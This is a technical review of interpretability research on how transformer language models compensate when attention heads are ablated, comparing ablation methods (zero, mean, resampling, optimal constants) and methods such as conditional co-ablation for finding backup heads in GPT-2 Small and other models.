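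When Patrawala and colleagues removed a layer's contribution from what the next layer reads, the next layer's output now pointed partly in the same direction as the missing contribution, especially in early layers. If the next layer had only been canceling what it read, we would expect its output to become neutral in that direction. It may have been adding some of the same content all along, hidden by the cancellation, or it may have started adding it after the removal. They caution that complete removal puts the model in a state that would not occur in normal use, and that the effect may be unrelated to ordinary cancellation.

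GPT-2 lacks this pattern, so the pattern can't explain the backup heads in GPT-2 Small. However, GPT-2 Small does have another kind of opposition, copy suppression.

### Recovery from damaged inputs

Models can also compensate for damage to their input. Garg and Beck (2026), in *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, trained small attention-only models to continue number sequences such as "2, 5, 3, 6, 4, 7". When they removed or replaced some of the numbers, the models often still gave the right continuation, although they had seen only undamaged sequences in training. Some recovery can therefore appear without training on damaged inputs.

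To find where the recovery happens, Garg and Beck restored the model's normal activity at one position at a time. In the first layer of their 10-layer model, restoring a damaged position had about 20 times as much effect as restoring an undamaged one. By the fourth or fifth layer, restoring undamaged positions had more effect, and in the last layers nearly all of the effect came from restoring the position where the model makes its prediction. They found a similar shift in pretrained models with 1 billion to 32 billion parameters.

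Recovery did not appear to depend on the heads of any one layer. Removing four, six or even all eight of a layer's heads left accuracy close to normal on average across layers, though the average could hide one layer that matters more. The sequences are also redundant, since a few correct numbers are often enough to work out the rule.

Garg and Beck also measured how closely the model's output followed a straight-line approximation as they moved its internal state from normal to damaged. Successful recoveries stayed close to the approximation, while failures departed from it several times as much. This resembles the smooth responses in the ablation studies and does not suggest that successful recovery depends on a sudden switch. But the result is a correlation, and Garg and Beck treat recovery from damaged inputs as related to self-repair but distinct from it. An ablation can create internal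 states that no input text, damaged or not, would produce.

### Why would a model repair itself?

Deployed models do not lose heads while processing text, so it is not obvious why training would protect against such a loss. Dropout is not the general explanation, because McGrath and colleagues found the Hydra effect in a Chinchilla model trained without dropout or any method that randomly skips whole layers.

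Dropout could still affect how, or how much, a model compensates. Patrawala and colleagues tentatively link the lack of cancellation in GPT-2 and Phi to dropout. A layer may learn not to rely on a neighboring layer's exact output if dropout sometimes removes part of it. A proper test would compare models that differ only in whether they were trained with dropout, which none of these studies did.

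Self-repair may also develop because heads sometimes fail by accident during training. A head might attend to the wrong token on some inputs, and training would then favor later components that make up for the error. This explanation doesn't require dropout, so it is compatible with the Chinchilla result. The evidence is only indirect. In Garg and Beck's number-sequence model, accuracy fell to 50% when about 40% of a sequence was damaged. After further training on moderately damaged sequences, the model could tolerate 90% damage. Training on failures can therefore greatly improve recovery, at least when the failures are in the input. If the same is true of internal failures, models should compensate most for heads that often make errors on ordinary text, but the ablation studies do not measure how often each head does so.

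Rushing and Nanda prefer a third explanation, the iterative inference hypothesis. On this account, each layer's input is a rough estimate of the answer, and the layer tends to reduce the remaining error. Several heads at different depths can make the same correction. The first to act also produces a signal that the correction has been made, which keeps later heads from repeating it. If a researcher removes the first head, the signal never appears and a later head makes the correction.

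We can write a simple version of this as an equation. Suppose the right token's logit should be $t$, the head under study adds $h$, and the rest of the model has supplied $R$ so far. At dose $\lambda$, a later component corrects a fraction $\eta$ of the remaining error:

$$E(\lambda) = \eta\,\bigl(t - R - \lambda h\bigr) = \eta\,(t - R) - \eta h\,\lambda$$

This has the same form as the counterweight law, with $\text{own} = \eta(t - R)$ and $\gamma = -\eta h$. Take $t = 5$, $h = 3$ and $\eta = 0.5$. If $R$ is 3, the guess in the intact model is 6, which is too high, so the later component subtracts 0.5. If $R$ is 1, the guess is 4, which is too low, so it adds 0.5. Once the head is removed, the component adds 1 when $R$ is 3 and 2 when $R$ is 1. These two cases match two of the invented components in the earlier table. The same component can therefore oppose a head on one prompt and back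 it up on another while following the same rule.

Some evidence favors this account. Rushing and Nanda took a head's output, added it to the residual stream that the head reads, and ran the model again. One head in GPT-2 Medium then contributed less, as if less of its output was needed, and the reduction grew with the amount they added. But other heads contributed more, which is the opposite of what we would expect from a component that corrects errors.

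The account also has trouble explaining specialized circuits. In the IOI task, certain heads steer the name movers away from the repeated name, and Rushing and Nanda doubt that later layers could easily repeat such a complex job. They also have the impression that models do not repair previous-token and induction heads, perhaps because their jobs are so basic that a model always has particular heads for them. If careful measurements confirm this for induction heads, the hypothesis will have trouble explaining it. The previous-token head's record stays available to later layers unless something erases it, so a later induction head could use it to make the same copy.

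Self-repair may also have no purpose. Rushing and Nanda first assumed that models repaired themselves deliberately, but they changed their minds because normalization produces some repair without any response from later heads or neurons. This also counts against the claim that counterweights explain all self-repair. They suspect that other cases are side effects of pushing a model into states it did not encounter in training.

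## Choosing what to put in place of the removed head

If some self-repair is a side effect of unfamiliar internal states, a more natural replacement for the head's output should cause less of it. The replacement can also do damage that a researcher might mistake for the effect of losing the head.

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two kinds of damage that ablation can do. Deletion removes information about the current text that later components were using. Spoofing adds false information, which can make later components respond as if to a different text, or give them a combination of signals that never occurred in training. A test of whether a head matters should measure deletion and keep spoofing small.

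### One prompt under different replacements

Suppose that in the earlier prompt, "kite plum drum kite", an induction head attends entirely to "plum" and adds 4 to the logit of "plum". The head also adds 1 to the logit of every noun, whatever the text. There are 100 nouns, and each is equally likely to be the one the head copies. The table gives the head's contribution to three logits, before any later component responds.

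| What replaces the head's output | "plum" | "fork" | "the" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing (intact head) | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| Zeros | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Its mean over many repeating texts | 1.04 | 1.04 | 0 |
| Its output on "lamp fork coin lamp" | 1 | 5 | 0 |
| Its output on "kite plum coin kite" | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| Its output on "kite plum drum sock" | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Its output with uniform attention | 2 | 1 | 0 |
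| The constant that minimizes the loss | 1.43 | 1.43 | 0 |

Replacing the head's output with zeros removes everything the head wrote, including the push towards nouns, which has nothing to do with copying. If later components rely on that push, removing it causes damage that looks like a loss of induction. Zero is not a natural "off" value for most components, though Li and Janson point out that it could become one in a model trained with dropout, which learns to treat a zero as missing information. But dropout also encourages redundancy, which itself makes single ablations harder to interpret.

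The head's mean output keeps its push towards nouns but spreads its copying signal thinly over all 100 nouns. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) explain in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* that mean and resample ablation delete only the information that varies across the chosen set of texts. If every text in the set repeats, for example, the mean can still carry the information that the text is repeating. The mean can also be unlike the inputs later components normally receive, since no single text makes this head spread its copying signal over all 100 nouns.

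Resampling replaces the head's output with one that the head produced on another text, so the replacement has a normal size and form. If the other text is "lamp fork coin lamp", the replacement promotes "fork". The head's contribution to the lead of "plum" over "fork" then falls from 4 to −4, whereas deletion would bring it to 0.

Averaging over many source texts removes this bias from the logits. In the example, the average contribution over all 100 nouns is the same as under mean ablation. The loss does not average out this way, because a confident wrong prediction raises it more than an uncertain one. In the Hydra experiment, averaging over 15 replacement prompts brought the ablated layer's direct effect close to zero. But the effect varied widely between single replacements, so a result from one replacement text is weak evidence. McGrath and colleagues concluded from this variation that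 resampling needs a reasonably large sample.

A matched counterfactual prompt changes as few tokens as possible. "Kite plum drum sock" contains no earlier "sock", so the head has nothing to copy and only its push towards nouns remains. Because the two prompts share most of their tokens, the replacement conflicts less with the information in other components. But it also keeps some information about the original prompt, so it is only a partial ablation in Li and Janson's terms. Researchers also have to design the prompt pairs, which is easy for word lists but hard for ordinary prose.

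The replacement prompt can also contain a different match. "Kite drum plum kite" makes the head promote "drum", so the head's contribution to the lead of "plum" over "drum" falls by 8 instead of 4. This design measures the difference between promoting one answer and promoting the other, whereas "kite plum drum sock" measures the loss of one answer, so their effects aren't directly comparable.

Uniform attention replaces the head's attention pattern with equal weights but doesn't change what the head copies from each position. With four positions, each weight is 0.25, so "plum" still gains 1 from copying, and "kite", which appears twice, gains 2. In a longer text each word's share would be smaller. This replacement can test whether the head's attention pattern matters, but the head's output still contains information about which words are present.

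### Why the source text must not repeat in the same way

The row for "kite plum coin kite" is identical to the row for the intact head. The source text contains the same pair of words, so the head produces the same output and the ablation removes nothing. A researcher using this text would measure no effect and might conclude that the head does nothing.

Exact matches like this are rare when the source is unrelated text, but likely when it comes from the same narrow task. The source "lamp fork coin lamp" causes a less obvious problem. It shares no words with the original text, but position 4 still repeats position 1. Some induction in GPT-2 may rely on the *position* of the earlier occurrence instead of the token. That position is the same in both texts, so resampling would leave the correct information in place.

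The usual replacement prompts for the IOI task use three different names, as in "When Gary and Nora went to the store, Naomi bought flowers for". No name repeats, so the heads that detect repetition have none to detect. Another ordinary IOI sentence with new names in the same order would still have the repeated name in the same position, and its activations would carry that information. For an induction head, the safest source is therefore a text with no repetition at the relevant positions. The same applies to the texts averaged for mean ablation.

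### The effect on the normalization scale

When an ablation shortens the residual stream vector, the final normalization step amplifies all remaining contributions. In their test of Pythia-160M's head 11.2, Rushing and Nanda also tried replacing the head's output with zeros and with means. The table gives the share of the head's high-effect tokens on which the normalization scale shifted in the direction that causes repair.

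| Replacement | Share of tokens |
| --- | --- |
| Zeros | 100% |
| Mean | 98.75% |
| Resampled output | 90.66% |

Replacing the head's output with zeros restores none of the length it contributed. Using the mean output restores little if the head's outputs point in different directions. A resampled output has a normal length, so it sometimes restores some of the lost length, but the shift still occurred on more than 90% of tokens.

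These percentages count how often the scale shifted, not how far. The size can matter a great deal. Rushing and Nanda mention that ablating one late head can shorten the vector by around 5%. Take the earlier case of a token with a logit of 15, to which the head contributed 0.5. If the scale falls by 5%, every remaining contribution grows by about 5.3%, and

$$\Delta\text{logit} \approx 0.053 \times 15 - 1.053 \times 0.5 \approx +0.26$$

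The model now gives the right token a higher logit, although the removed head had been contributing positively to that logit. Rushing and Nanda observed such increases when they set the output of another last-layer head in Pythia-160M to zero. Only normalization follows that head.

The choice of replacement affects the scale more for some heads than for others. For one last-layer head in GPT-2 Small, all three replacements changed the scale by similar amounts, while for another head in the same layer, zeros had a more extreme effect. Rushing and Nanda chose both heads because they show the effect well. A researcher can measure the change by recording the scale before and after replacing the head's output, or prevent it by freezing the scale at its normal value.

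Matched prompts do not seem to shift the scale consistently in one direction. Ahmad and colleagues gave their core neurons the values from the opposite statement and measured the scale in three models, separately for true and false statements. Amplification rose slightly in three of the six cases and fell slightly in the other three, with factors between 0.992 and 1.080. However, they replaced only one or two neurons, and replacing a whole attention head could have a larger effect.

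### The constant that does the least damage

Li and Janson propose choosing the replacement by its results. If two replacements both remove all information about the text and one does more damage, the extra damage cannot come from the missing information. They therefore use the constant $a^*$ that keeps the model's predictions as close as possible to those of the intact model:

$$a^* = \arg\min_a\ \mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathcal{L}\bigl(M(x;\ A \leftarrow a),\ M(x)\bigr)$$

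Optimal ablation replaces the output of component $A$ with the constant $a$ that minimizes the average of $\mathcal{L}(M(x), M(x; A \leftarrow a))$ over texts $x$. Here $M(x)$ is the intact model's prediction, $M(x; A \leftarrow a)$ is its prediction when $A$ outputs $a$, and $\mathcal{L}$ measures how far apart the two are. No replacement that is independent of the text can have a lower average loss, because the loss from a randomly drawn replacement is an average over the losses from constants, and an average cannot be lower than its lowest member.

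In the worked example, the intact head's strong push for one noun raises the total probability of nouns. A constant cannot depend on which noun is right, so the optimal constant raises all nouns equally until their total probability is what it was with the head intact. If the rest of the model favors no noun over another, this takes 1.43 logits, compared with 1.04 under the mean. The optimal constant therefore erases the copying but also makes up for part of the copying's side effect on the total probability of nouns.

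Researchers find the constant by gradient descent, starting from the mean. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, uses up to 1,000 steps on batches of 20 examples, stopping early once the loss no longer improves. It computes each component's constant separately and then reuses the constants when many components are removed. This takes much less compute than finding new constants for every combination, but the reused constants may not be the best ones for removing several components together.

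Li and Janson compared the replacements on the IOI task, using every attention head and MLP layer in GPT-2 Small. The middle column shows how much more damage each method did than optimal ablation, for the median component. The last column shows how closely each method's ranking of components agreed with the ranking from matched prompts, where 1 is perfect agreement.

| Replacement | Damage relative to optimal ablation | Rank agreement with matched prompts |
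| --- | --- | --- |
| Zeros | 9.0 times | 0.590 |
| Mean | 3.0 times | 0.825 |
| Resampled output | 5.6 times | 0.828 |
| Matched prompt | 1.1 times | 1 |
| Optimal constant | 1 | 0.907 |

Resampling did more damage than the mean, which fits the worked example, where resampling promotes a wrong word. So resampling disturbs the normalization scale less often than the mean but inserts more false information. Which problem is worse depends on whether the researcher measures the loss or a single logit averaged over many replacements. Resampling and the mean ranked components about equally well. Zeros are the weakest choice in both columns.

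### Standard ablations on the dose axis

On the dose axis of Ahmad and colleagues, where +1 is a component's normal value and −1 is its value on the opposite statement, a replacement value $v$ lands at

$$\lambda(v) = \frac{2(m - v)}{\Delta}$$

where $m$ is the midpoint of the two normal values and $\Delta$ is the partner's value minus the component's own. Take the neuron from the earlier example, whose activation was 6 on a true statement and 2 on its false partner:

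| Replacement value | Dose on the true statement | Dose on the false statement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 (zeros) | −2 | +2 |
| 4 (mean of a balanced set) | 0 | 0 |
| 6 (resampled from a true statement) | +1 | −1 |
| 2 (resampled from a false statement) | −1 | +1 |

On the true statement, zero ablation removes the neuron's support for "true" and also pushes the neuron past its value for a false statement. On the false statement, setting the neuron to zero doubles its normal signal. Zero would be neutral only if the midpoint were zero, and Ahmad and colleagues found that this is rarely the case for specialized neurons.

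The mean of a balanced set is neutral on average but not for every pair. Suppose another pair has activations of 7 and 6. Replacing 7 with the overall mean of 4 gives a dose of −5, because a change of 3 is large compared with the gap of 1 between the pair's normal values. In their data, the dose under mean ablation reached a magnitude of 5.1, well outside the range where the counterweight law holds. An unbalanced set also shifts the average. If three quarters of the reference statements are true, the average dose on true statements is +0.5, so half of the signal remains.

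When resampling from a balanced set of statements, about half the sources have the same answer as the original and change almost nothing, while the rest have the opposite answer and amount to a full swap. The variance of the dose was between 1.35 and 2.48, depending on the neuron. This variation could account for some of the noise between replacement prompts, since researchers who draw different source texts give different doses. With unrelated text as the source, the average dose depends on the neuron's typical value in such text. If that value is near zero, resampling amounts to zero ablation with added noise.

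These figures come from neurons with two possible answers. An induction head can copy any word, so no single pair of values defines its dose. In such cases, Ahmad and colleagues expect the dose to differ between later components. A source with the same answer is still a problem, as with "kite plum coin kite".

### How far circuit scores depend on the choice

Researchers often claim that a small circuit of components accounts for a behavior. To test the claim, they ablate everything outside the circuit and measure how much of the behavior survives. The test replaces most of the model at once, so the choice of replacement matters even more than for a single head. For the IOI circuit, the usual score is

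$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{\text{right name's lead with only the circuit intact}}{\text{right name's lead in the full model}} \times 100\%$$

Wang and colleagues obtained a score of 87% with mean ablation. Miller and colleagues tested the same circuit in different ways. Resampling gave lower scores than mean ablation, but the difference was statistically significant only when they ablated whole components rather than single connections between them. Ablating connections gave much higher scores than ablating components, with a median well above 100% in the version closest to the original hypothesis. Computing the mean from more texts also raised the score. Some other combinations gave scores below 0%, meaning that the supposed circuit ranked the wrong name above the right one.

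The score also depends on how it is averaged. Suppose the full model's lead is 1 on one prompt and 5 on another, and the circuit's lead is 2 and 4. The ratio of the averages is 100%, but the average of the ratios, 200% and 80%, is 140%. Miller and colleagues found the same kind of gap in the IOI circuit, where a few prompts had scores in the tens of thousands of percent. An average can therefore be near 100% even when the circuit does not reproduce the model's behavior on many prompts.

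To test whether one replacement is correct, Miller and colleagues used tiny transformers compiled from known programs. One program computes what share of the characters so far are "x". Its attention head uses the input connection only for position information, which is the same for every text of that length. The connection therefore appears unnecessary under resampling, which restores identical information, but essential when zeros replace that information. Three automatic search methods had previously failed to recover the "true" circuit fully because it had been defined using zeros, while the methods used resampling. When the true circuit was redefined to fit resampling, all three recovered it perfectly.

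Miller and colleagues conclude that the replacement partly defines the task. In the IOI case, zero ablation tests the whole task, including the decision to answer with a name, while mean ablation tests only the choice between names. Similarly, replacing an induction head's output with zeros tests whether the model needs anything the head writes. Replacing it with a mean over repeating texts tests only whether the model needs the head to select the right word.

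Li and Janson found that the choice of replacement can also change how good a known circuit looks. With resampling, means or matched prompts, automatic searches found smaller IOI circuits with about 85% less loss than the one Wang and colleagues built by hand. With optimal constants, the best circuit of the same size had only 29% less loss. They take this as a sign that earlier methods penalized the hand-built circuit for spoofing. However, constants fitted to the task can also supply whatever all its prompts share, such as a general push towards names, and so make any circuit look more complete.

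A related choice is how to corrupt the prompt in activation patching, which starts from a damaged run and restores one component at a time. On 500 IOI prompts, Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, compared adding random noise to the repeated name with swapping that name for the other one in the sentence. The two methods picked out different sets of heads. Each found only one of the circuit's two induction heads on all three measures tested, so using either method alone would have missed the other head.

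Noise also disturbed heads that should have kept working. In normal runs, the name movers gave 58% of their attention to the right name. They attended just as strongly to the other name after the swap, but noise split their attention, with 26% going to one name and 21% to the other. Restoring the heads that direct the name movers' attention then brought back the right name's full lead after the swap, but only about half of it after noise. Zhang and Nanda call this tentative evidence that noise puts the model into unfamiliar states, and they recommend matched prompts where possible.

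The results also depend on which word is changed. Changing the repeated "John" missed most of the name movers, while changing "Mary" and the first "John" revealed all three with almost every method. Each change removes different information and so reveals the heads that handle it. To find the heads involved in induction, a researcher could change the first "kite" in one test and "plum" in another.

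### Resampling does not stop self-repair

A well-chosen replacement reduces artifacts, but it does not stop later components from compensating for the removed head. McGrath and colleagues and Rushing and Nanda both used resampled outputs, so the self-repair they measured occurred despite any protection resampling offers.

Compensation continues whichever replacement is used, because every successful ablation removes the signal and later components respond to its loss. Suppose a copy-suppression head normally subtracts 1 from the logit of "plum" because earlier heads predict it. Replacing the induction head's output with zeros, a mean or its output on "lamp fork coin lamp" weakens the prediction of "plum", and therefore the suppression. The replacement can still affect which token is suppressed. The output from "lamp fork coin lamp" promotes "fork", but the suppression head doesn't suppress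 it because "fork" isn't in the original prompt for the head to attend to. If the replacement promotes "drum", which does appear there, the head can suppress "drum".

Optimal ablation may even favor compensation. It selects the constant that changes the model's final predictions least after all later components have responded. If one constant activates a backup head and another does not, the method will tend to select the first, and the ablated head will look less important. Li and Janson acknowledge that their method may draw on mechanisms the model was not using. They consider this unlikely for complex tasks, because dormant duplicates would waste capacity. But backup name movers are a known example in GPT-2 Small on the IOI task, which Li and Janson also studied. A small loss under optimal ablation shows that the model can do the task without the head's information, but not whether it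 was using that information before.

Rushing and Nanda suggest avoiding zeros as replacement values, freezing the normalization scale, or using path patching, which changes a head's output only along chosen routes. Freezing the scale stops one source of repair, but backup heads, suppressing heads and MLP neurons can still compensate.

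## Finding backup heads by removing components together

Removing a dormant backup head on its own changes nothing, whatever value replaces its output. A researcher must also remove the head it backs up to see what the backup can do. Gong and colleagues built a search method on this idea, called conditional co-ablation. They tested it on the IOI task in GPT-2 Small, where Wang and colleagues had already found eight backup name movers, and then on induction heads in eight other models.

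### Why the intact model can hide a backup

Gong and colleagues use a simple formula to show how a backup can escape detection. Let $q$ be 1 while the main head works and 0 after its removal. Let $b$ be the backup's activity, which is 1 in both cases. The right token's logit is

$$\text{logit} = \text{base} + q + (1-q)\,b$$

While $q$ is 1, the factor $1-q$ is zero, so setting $b$ to 0 leaves the logit unchanged. The backup's gradient, the rate at which the logit changes with $b$, is also zero. A head with no connection to the logit would give the same measurements. Once $q$ is 0, removing the backup lowers the logit by 1, while removing the unconnected head still has no effect.

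This argument assumes that the backup is perfectly dormant and that the scores describe each head separately in the intact model. Real backups may be detectable in other ways, such as by being active on the same prompts as the heads they back up.

### Eleven heads in GPT-2 Small

In the intact model, the right name's logit is 2.57 higher than the wrong name's on average. Gong and colleagues set heads' outputs to zero, first one head at a time and then in groups, and measured how much this difference shrank.

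| Heads removed | Sum of losses when removed one at a time | Loss when removed together |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 name movers | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| 8 backups | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| All 11 | 0.67 | 1.30 |

Removing heads from the same group together causes a loss close to the sum of the losses from removing each head alone, but removing heads from both groups together causes a loss almost twice that sum. For random sets of the same size, the joint loss is about equal to the sum, so removing many heads at once does not by itself produce the excess loss.

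For two components $A$ and $B$, the excess is called the interaction. If $L$ is the loss from a removal, then

$$I(A,B) = L(A,B) - L(A) - L(B)$$

Treating the name movers as $A$ and the backups as $B$ gives 1.30 − 0.28 − 0.30 = 0.72. Removing the backups lowers performance by 0.30 when the name movers are intact and by 1.02 when they have been removed.

In the same experiments, holding the backups at their normal output after removing the name movers lowered the right name's lead by 0.57 logits, compared with 1.02 for removing the backups as well. A little over half of the backups' importance in the damaged model therefore seems to come from their response to the damage, and the rest from their normal output. With all eleven heads removed, the right name still leads by 1.27 logits, about half of the original lead, so other components must also support it.

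### The conditional co-ablation score

The researcher first chooses a primary set $S$, the heads whose backups they want to find. They then score every other head $u$ in five steps.

1. Run the intact model and record the logits of all tokens, $z_0$, and their probabilities, $p$.
2. Remove $u$ alone and compute the change in the logits, $\delta_u = z_0 - z_u$.
3. Remove $S$ and record the logits, $z_S$.
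4. Remove $S$ and $u$ together and compute the further change, $\delta_{u|S} = z_S - z_{S,u}$.
5. Subtract the size of the change in step 2 from the size of the change in step 4.

The size of a change $\delta$ is its variance across the vocabulary, weighted by the intact model's probabilities and averaged over prompts:

$$E(\delta) = \sum_i p_i\,(\delta_i - \bar\delta)^2, \qquad \bar\delta = \sum_i p_i\,\delta_i$$

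$$\text{score}(u) = E(\delta_{u|S}) - E(\delta_u)$$

Subtracting $\bar\delta$ removes any shift that all the logits share, since such a shift does not affect the probabilities. Suppose "Mary" has a probability of 0.8 and "John" has a probability of 0.2. If removing a head from the intact model lowers only the logit of "Mary", by 0.5, the size is 0.04. If removing the head after the name movers are gone lowers that logit by 2, the size is 0.64, so the head scores 0.64 − 0.04 = 0.60.

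The score measures how much a head's effect grows in size, whether that effect is positive or negative. A suppressing head that subtracts 2 in the intact model and only 1 after removal would score −0.48 in this example, even though the change helps "Mary". The method selects heads that become more important, so it tends to miss compensation from weaker suppression.

If $S$ is a single head $s$, the change in $u$'s effect is exactly the interaction formula applied to the logits:

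$$\delta_{u|s} - \delta_u = \delta_{s,u} - \delta_s - \delta_u$$

With several heads in $S$, the change also includes interactions among three or more heads, which no test of pairs can measure. *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* (2026) gives an extreme case, in which three inputs are informative only when all are present. Their joint benefit is ½, but one family of pairwise scores gives 0 and another gives ±¼. In the IOI circuit, the higher-order interactions add little, and a version of the score limited to pairs found the backups almost as well as the full score.

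### How well the score finds the known backups

Gong and colleagues ranked the 141 heads other than the three name movers and checked where the eight documented backups fell. They report the ROC-AUC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a head randomly chosen from the rest. A random ranking scores 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking scores 1.

| Ranking method | Model state | ROC-AUC |
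| --- | --- | --- |
| Single ablation | Intact | 0.603 |
| AtP* GradDrop, the best gradient method | Intact | 0.665 |
| Single ablation | Name movers removed | 0.758 |
| Conditional co-ablation | Both, compared | 0.941 |
| Co-activation with the name movers | Intact | 0.93 |

(AtP* uses gradients to estimate what removing each head would do. GradDrop repeats the estimate with one layer blocked at a time, so that opposing effects are less likely to cancel.)

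Most of the improvement comes from comparing the two states. AtP* reached 0.938 when Gong and colleagues computed it in both states and subtracted. Replacing outputs with means instead of zeros gave 0.974, and resampling them gave 0.961, so the result does not depend on using zeros.

The co-activation result weakens the claim that these backups are hidden in the intact model. Co-activation measures how closely the size of a head's output tracks the size of the name movers' outputs across prompts. Like conditional co-ablation, it requires knowing which heads are the name movers, but it doesn't require removing any heads. Some of its success comes from depth, because all eight backups are in the last three layers. Among heads in those layers, co-activation scored 0.776 and conditional co-ablation scored 0.909.

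A ranking with a high ROC-AUC can also include heads that aren't documented backups near the top. Four of the eight highest-scoring heads were documented backups, and the top 20 contained six of the eight documented backups.

The documented labels are somewhat circular, since Wang and colleagues chose these heads by how they behaved after the name movers were removed. Gong and colleagues therefore made a second list using only attention patterns, weights and direct effects in the intact model. It has five heads, which are three of the documented backups plus 11.1 and 11.6. On this list, conditional co-ablation scored 0.983, co-activation 0.955 and single ablation 0.444.

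### Removing the wrong heads

The backups do not grow in response to just any damage. Random primary sets of three heads that did about as much damage as the name movers gave a ROC-AUC of only 0.43. In a stricter test, Gong and colleagues searched 5,000 random triples for the 16 that best matched the name movers in damage, depth and size of the change in the output, and these averaged about 0.40. Removing the circuit's induction heads gave 0.36, and removing its S-inhibition heads, which steer the name movers away from the repeated name, gave 0.69.

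Leaving out some primary heads harms the method less than including unrelated ones. Removing only one of the three name movers still gave a ROC-AUC of 0.94, while adding four unrelated heads to the full set lowered it to 0.74. Normalization does not explain the backups' growth, because freezing the normalization scale raised the ROC-AUC to 0.983.

A head can grow in importance without repairing anything, so Gong and colleagues also froze the eight highest-scoring heads at their normal output after removing the name movers. The correct name's lead fell by a further 0.90 logits, compared with 0.57 for the documented backups and 0.27 for random heads, so the selected heads' response was helping. But a large drop from freezing does not show which heads are the backups. Freezing the top eight heads by co-activation lowered the lead by 1.97 logits, and freezing the top eight by AtP* lowered it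 by 1.36, even though none of the AtP* heads was a documented backup.

Removing the selected heads gives a more modest result. If they were equivalent to the documented backups, removing either set along with the name movers should leave the same lead on each prompt. Instead, the leads differed by 0.99 logits on average, compared with 1.24 for random heads.

The documented backup heads also behave differently from one another. In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) measured each head's effect with and without the name movers, using replacement values from sentences with three different names. Removing head 10.2 reduced the right name's lead by 0.05 logits in the intact model and by 0.31 without the name movers, as expected of a backup. Heads 9.0, 10.1 and 10.10 helped about equally in both conditions, with effects that changed by no more than 0.02.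 Head 11.2 lowered the lead by 0.36 in the intact model but raised it by 0.24 without the name movers.

Ahmad and colleagues' view that ablation releases existing opposition fits head 11.2 but not head 10.2, which was slightly helpful from the start. Conditional co-ablation alone would not distinguish the two cases.

### Looking for backups of induction heads

For induction, Gong and colleagues had no list of known backups to recover. They used repeated random tokens and measured the log-probability each model assigned to the right token in the second copy. In each of eight models, the primary set was the four strongest induction heads. They used each selection method to choose ten more heads, then removed all fourteen. They divided the resulting loss by the loss from removing the same four heads with ten random ones, so a value of 1 means the method did no better than chance.

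| Model | Conditional co-ablation | Single ablation | AtP* | Next ten induction heads |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pythia-160M | 1.88 | 2.04 | 1.89 | 1.91 |
| Pythia-410M | 6.57 | 6.56 | 4.41 | 4.87 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 4.98 | 3.94 | 3.76 | 3.74 |
| GPT-Neo-1.3B | 4.60 | 8.76 | 7.68 | 6.94 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 2.99 | 2.74 | 2.12 | 2.50 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 22.46 | 3.15 | 22.36 | 3.68 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 2.80 | 2.55 | 3.52 | 4.05 |
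| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.89 | 3.82 | 2.11 | 1.84 |

Conditional co-ablation beat random selection in every model, but this is a weak test because most heads have nothing to do with induction. Taking the next ten heads ranked by induction behavior did more damage than conditional co-ablation in three of the eight models. Selecting heads by single ablation also did more damage in three models and practically tied in a fourth.

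The averages depend heavily on Qwen2.5-7B. When the three Pythia models are counted as one family, AtP* averages 6.86 across families, conditional co-ablation 6.70 and single ablation 4.20. Without Qwen, conditional co-ablation falls to 3.55, below single ablation at 4.41 and the next induction heads at 3.77.

The loss from removing all fourteen heads cannot show whether the ten heads are dormant backups or were already copying in the intact model, because it does not measure what the ten do while the other four still work. If all fourteen heads had been adding to the same logit, removing them would also do far more damage than removing four of them and ten unrelated heads.

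The comparison with single ablation suggests that many of the important heads were not dormant. Removing a perfectly dormant head alone has no effect, so single ablation could find it only by luck. Yet in half of the models, the heads chosen by single ablation were about as important as those chosen by conditional co-ablation, or more important. In Qwen, single ablation missed some important heads, but AtP*, which used only the intact model, found heads whose removal did almost the same damage. Some of the selected heads may still be true backups. To identify them, a researcher would have to remove the ten alone, the four alone and all fourteen, then compare the outputs of the ten before and after the four are removed.

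The freezing tests on GPT-2 Small measured repair directly. After the induction heads were removed, the rank correlation between a head's conditional co-ablation score and the loss from freezing that head was +0.193, where 1 would be perfect agreement. A high score is therefore only weak evidence that a particular head repairs the loss of induction heads. The correlation was almost the same for the name movers, at +0.204, so the score predicts poorly how much each head repairs, even though it succeeded in finding documented backups.

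### AND, OR and additive combinations

Interactions can be negative as well as positive. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes three ways components can combine and illustrates them with a tiny transformer. Here $A$ and $B$ are both 1 when active, except in the additive case, where $B$ is 1.5.

| Combination | Output | Loss without A | Loss without B | Loss without both | Interaction | Gain from restoring only A |
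| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AND | $\max(0, A+B-1)$ | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| OR | $\min(1, A+B)$ | 0 | 0 | 1 | +1 | 1 |
| Additive | $A+B$ | 1 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 0 | 1 |

The last column shows the effect of restoring one component in a run where neither works. Restoration finds both members of an OR combination, which single removals miss, but it misses both members of an AND combination. Chen and colleagues therefore search for important connections twice, once by removal and once by restoration. They label connections found only by removal as AND, those found only by restoration as OR, and those found by both as additive.

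In GPT-2 Small on the IOI task, they removed either one or two connections into the same component. Removing two AND connections did about as much damage as removing one, while removing two additive connections did much more damage than removing one. Removing one OR connection had little effect. These results give some support to the labels, although the sorting already relied on similar interventions. The labels also depend on both searches returning a similar number of connections. If the removal search finds many more than the restoration search, some additive connections are mislabeled as AND.

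Chen and colleagues found that an induction head in this circuit is part of an AND combination: it needs input from both a previous-token head and a duplicate-token head, which detects that a name has appeared before. But several induction heads feed the same S-inhibition head in an OR combination, so removing one of them may have little effect on that S-inhibition head.

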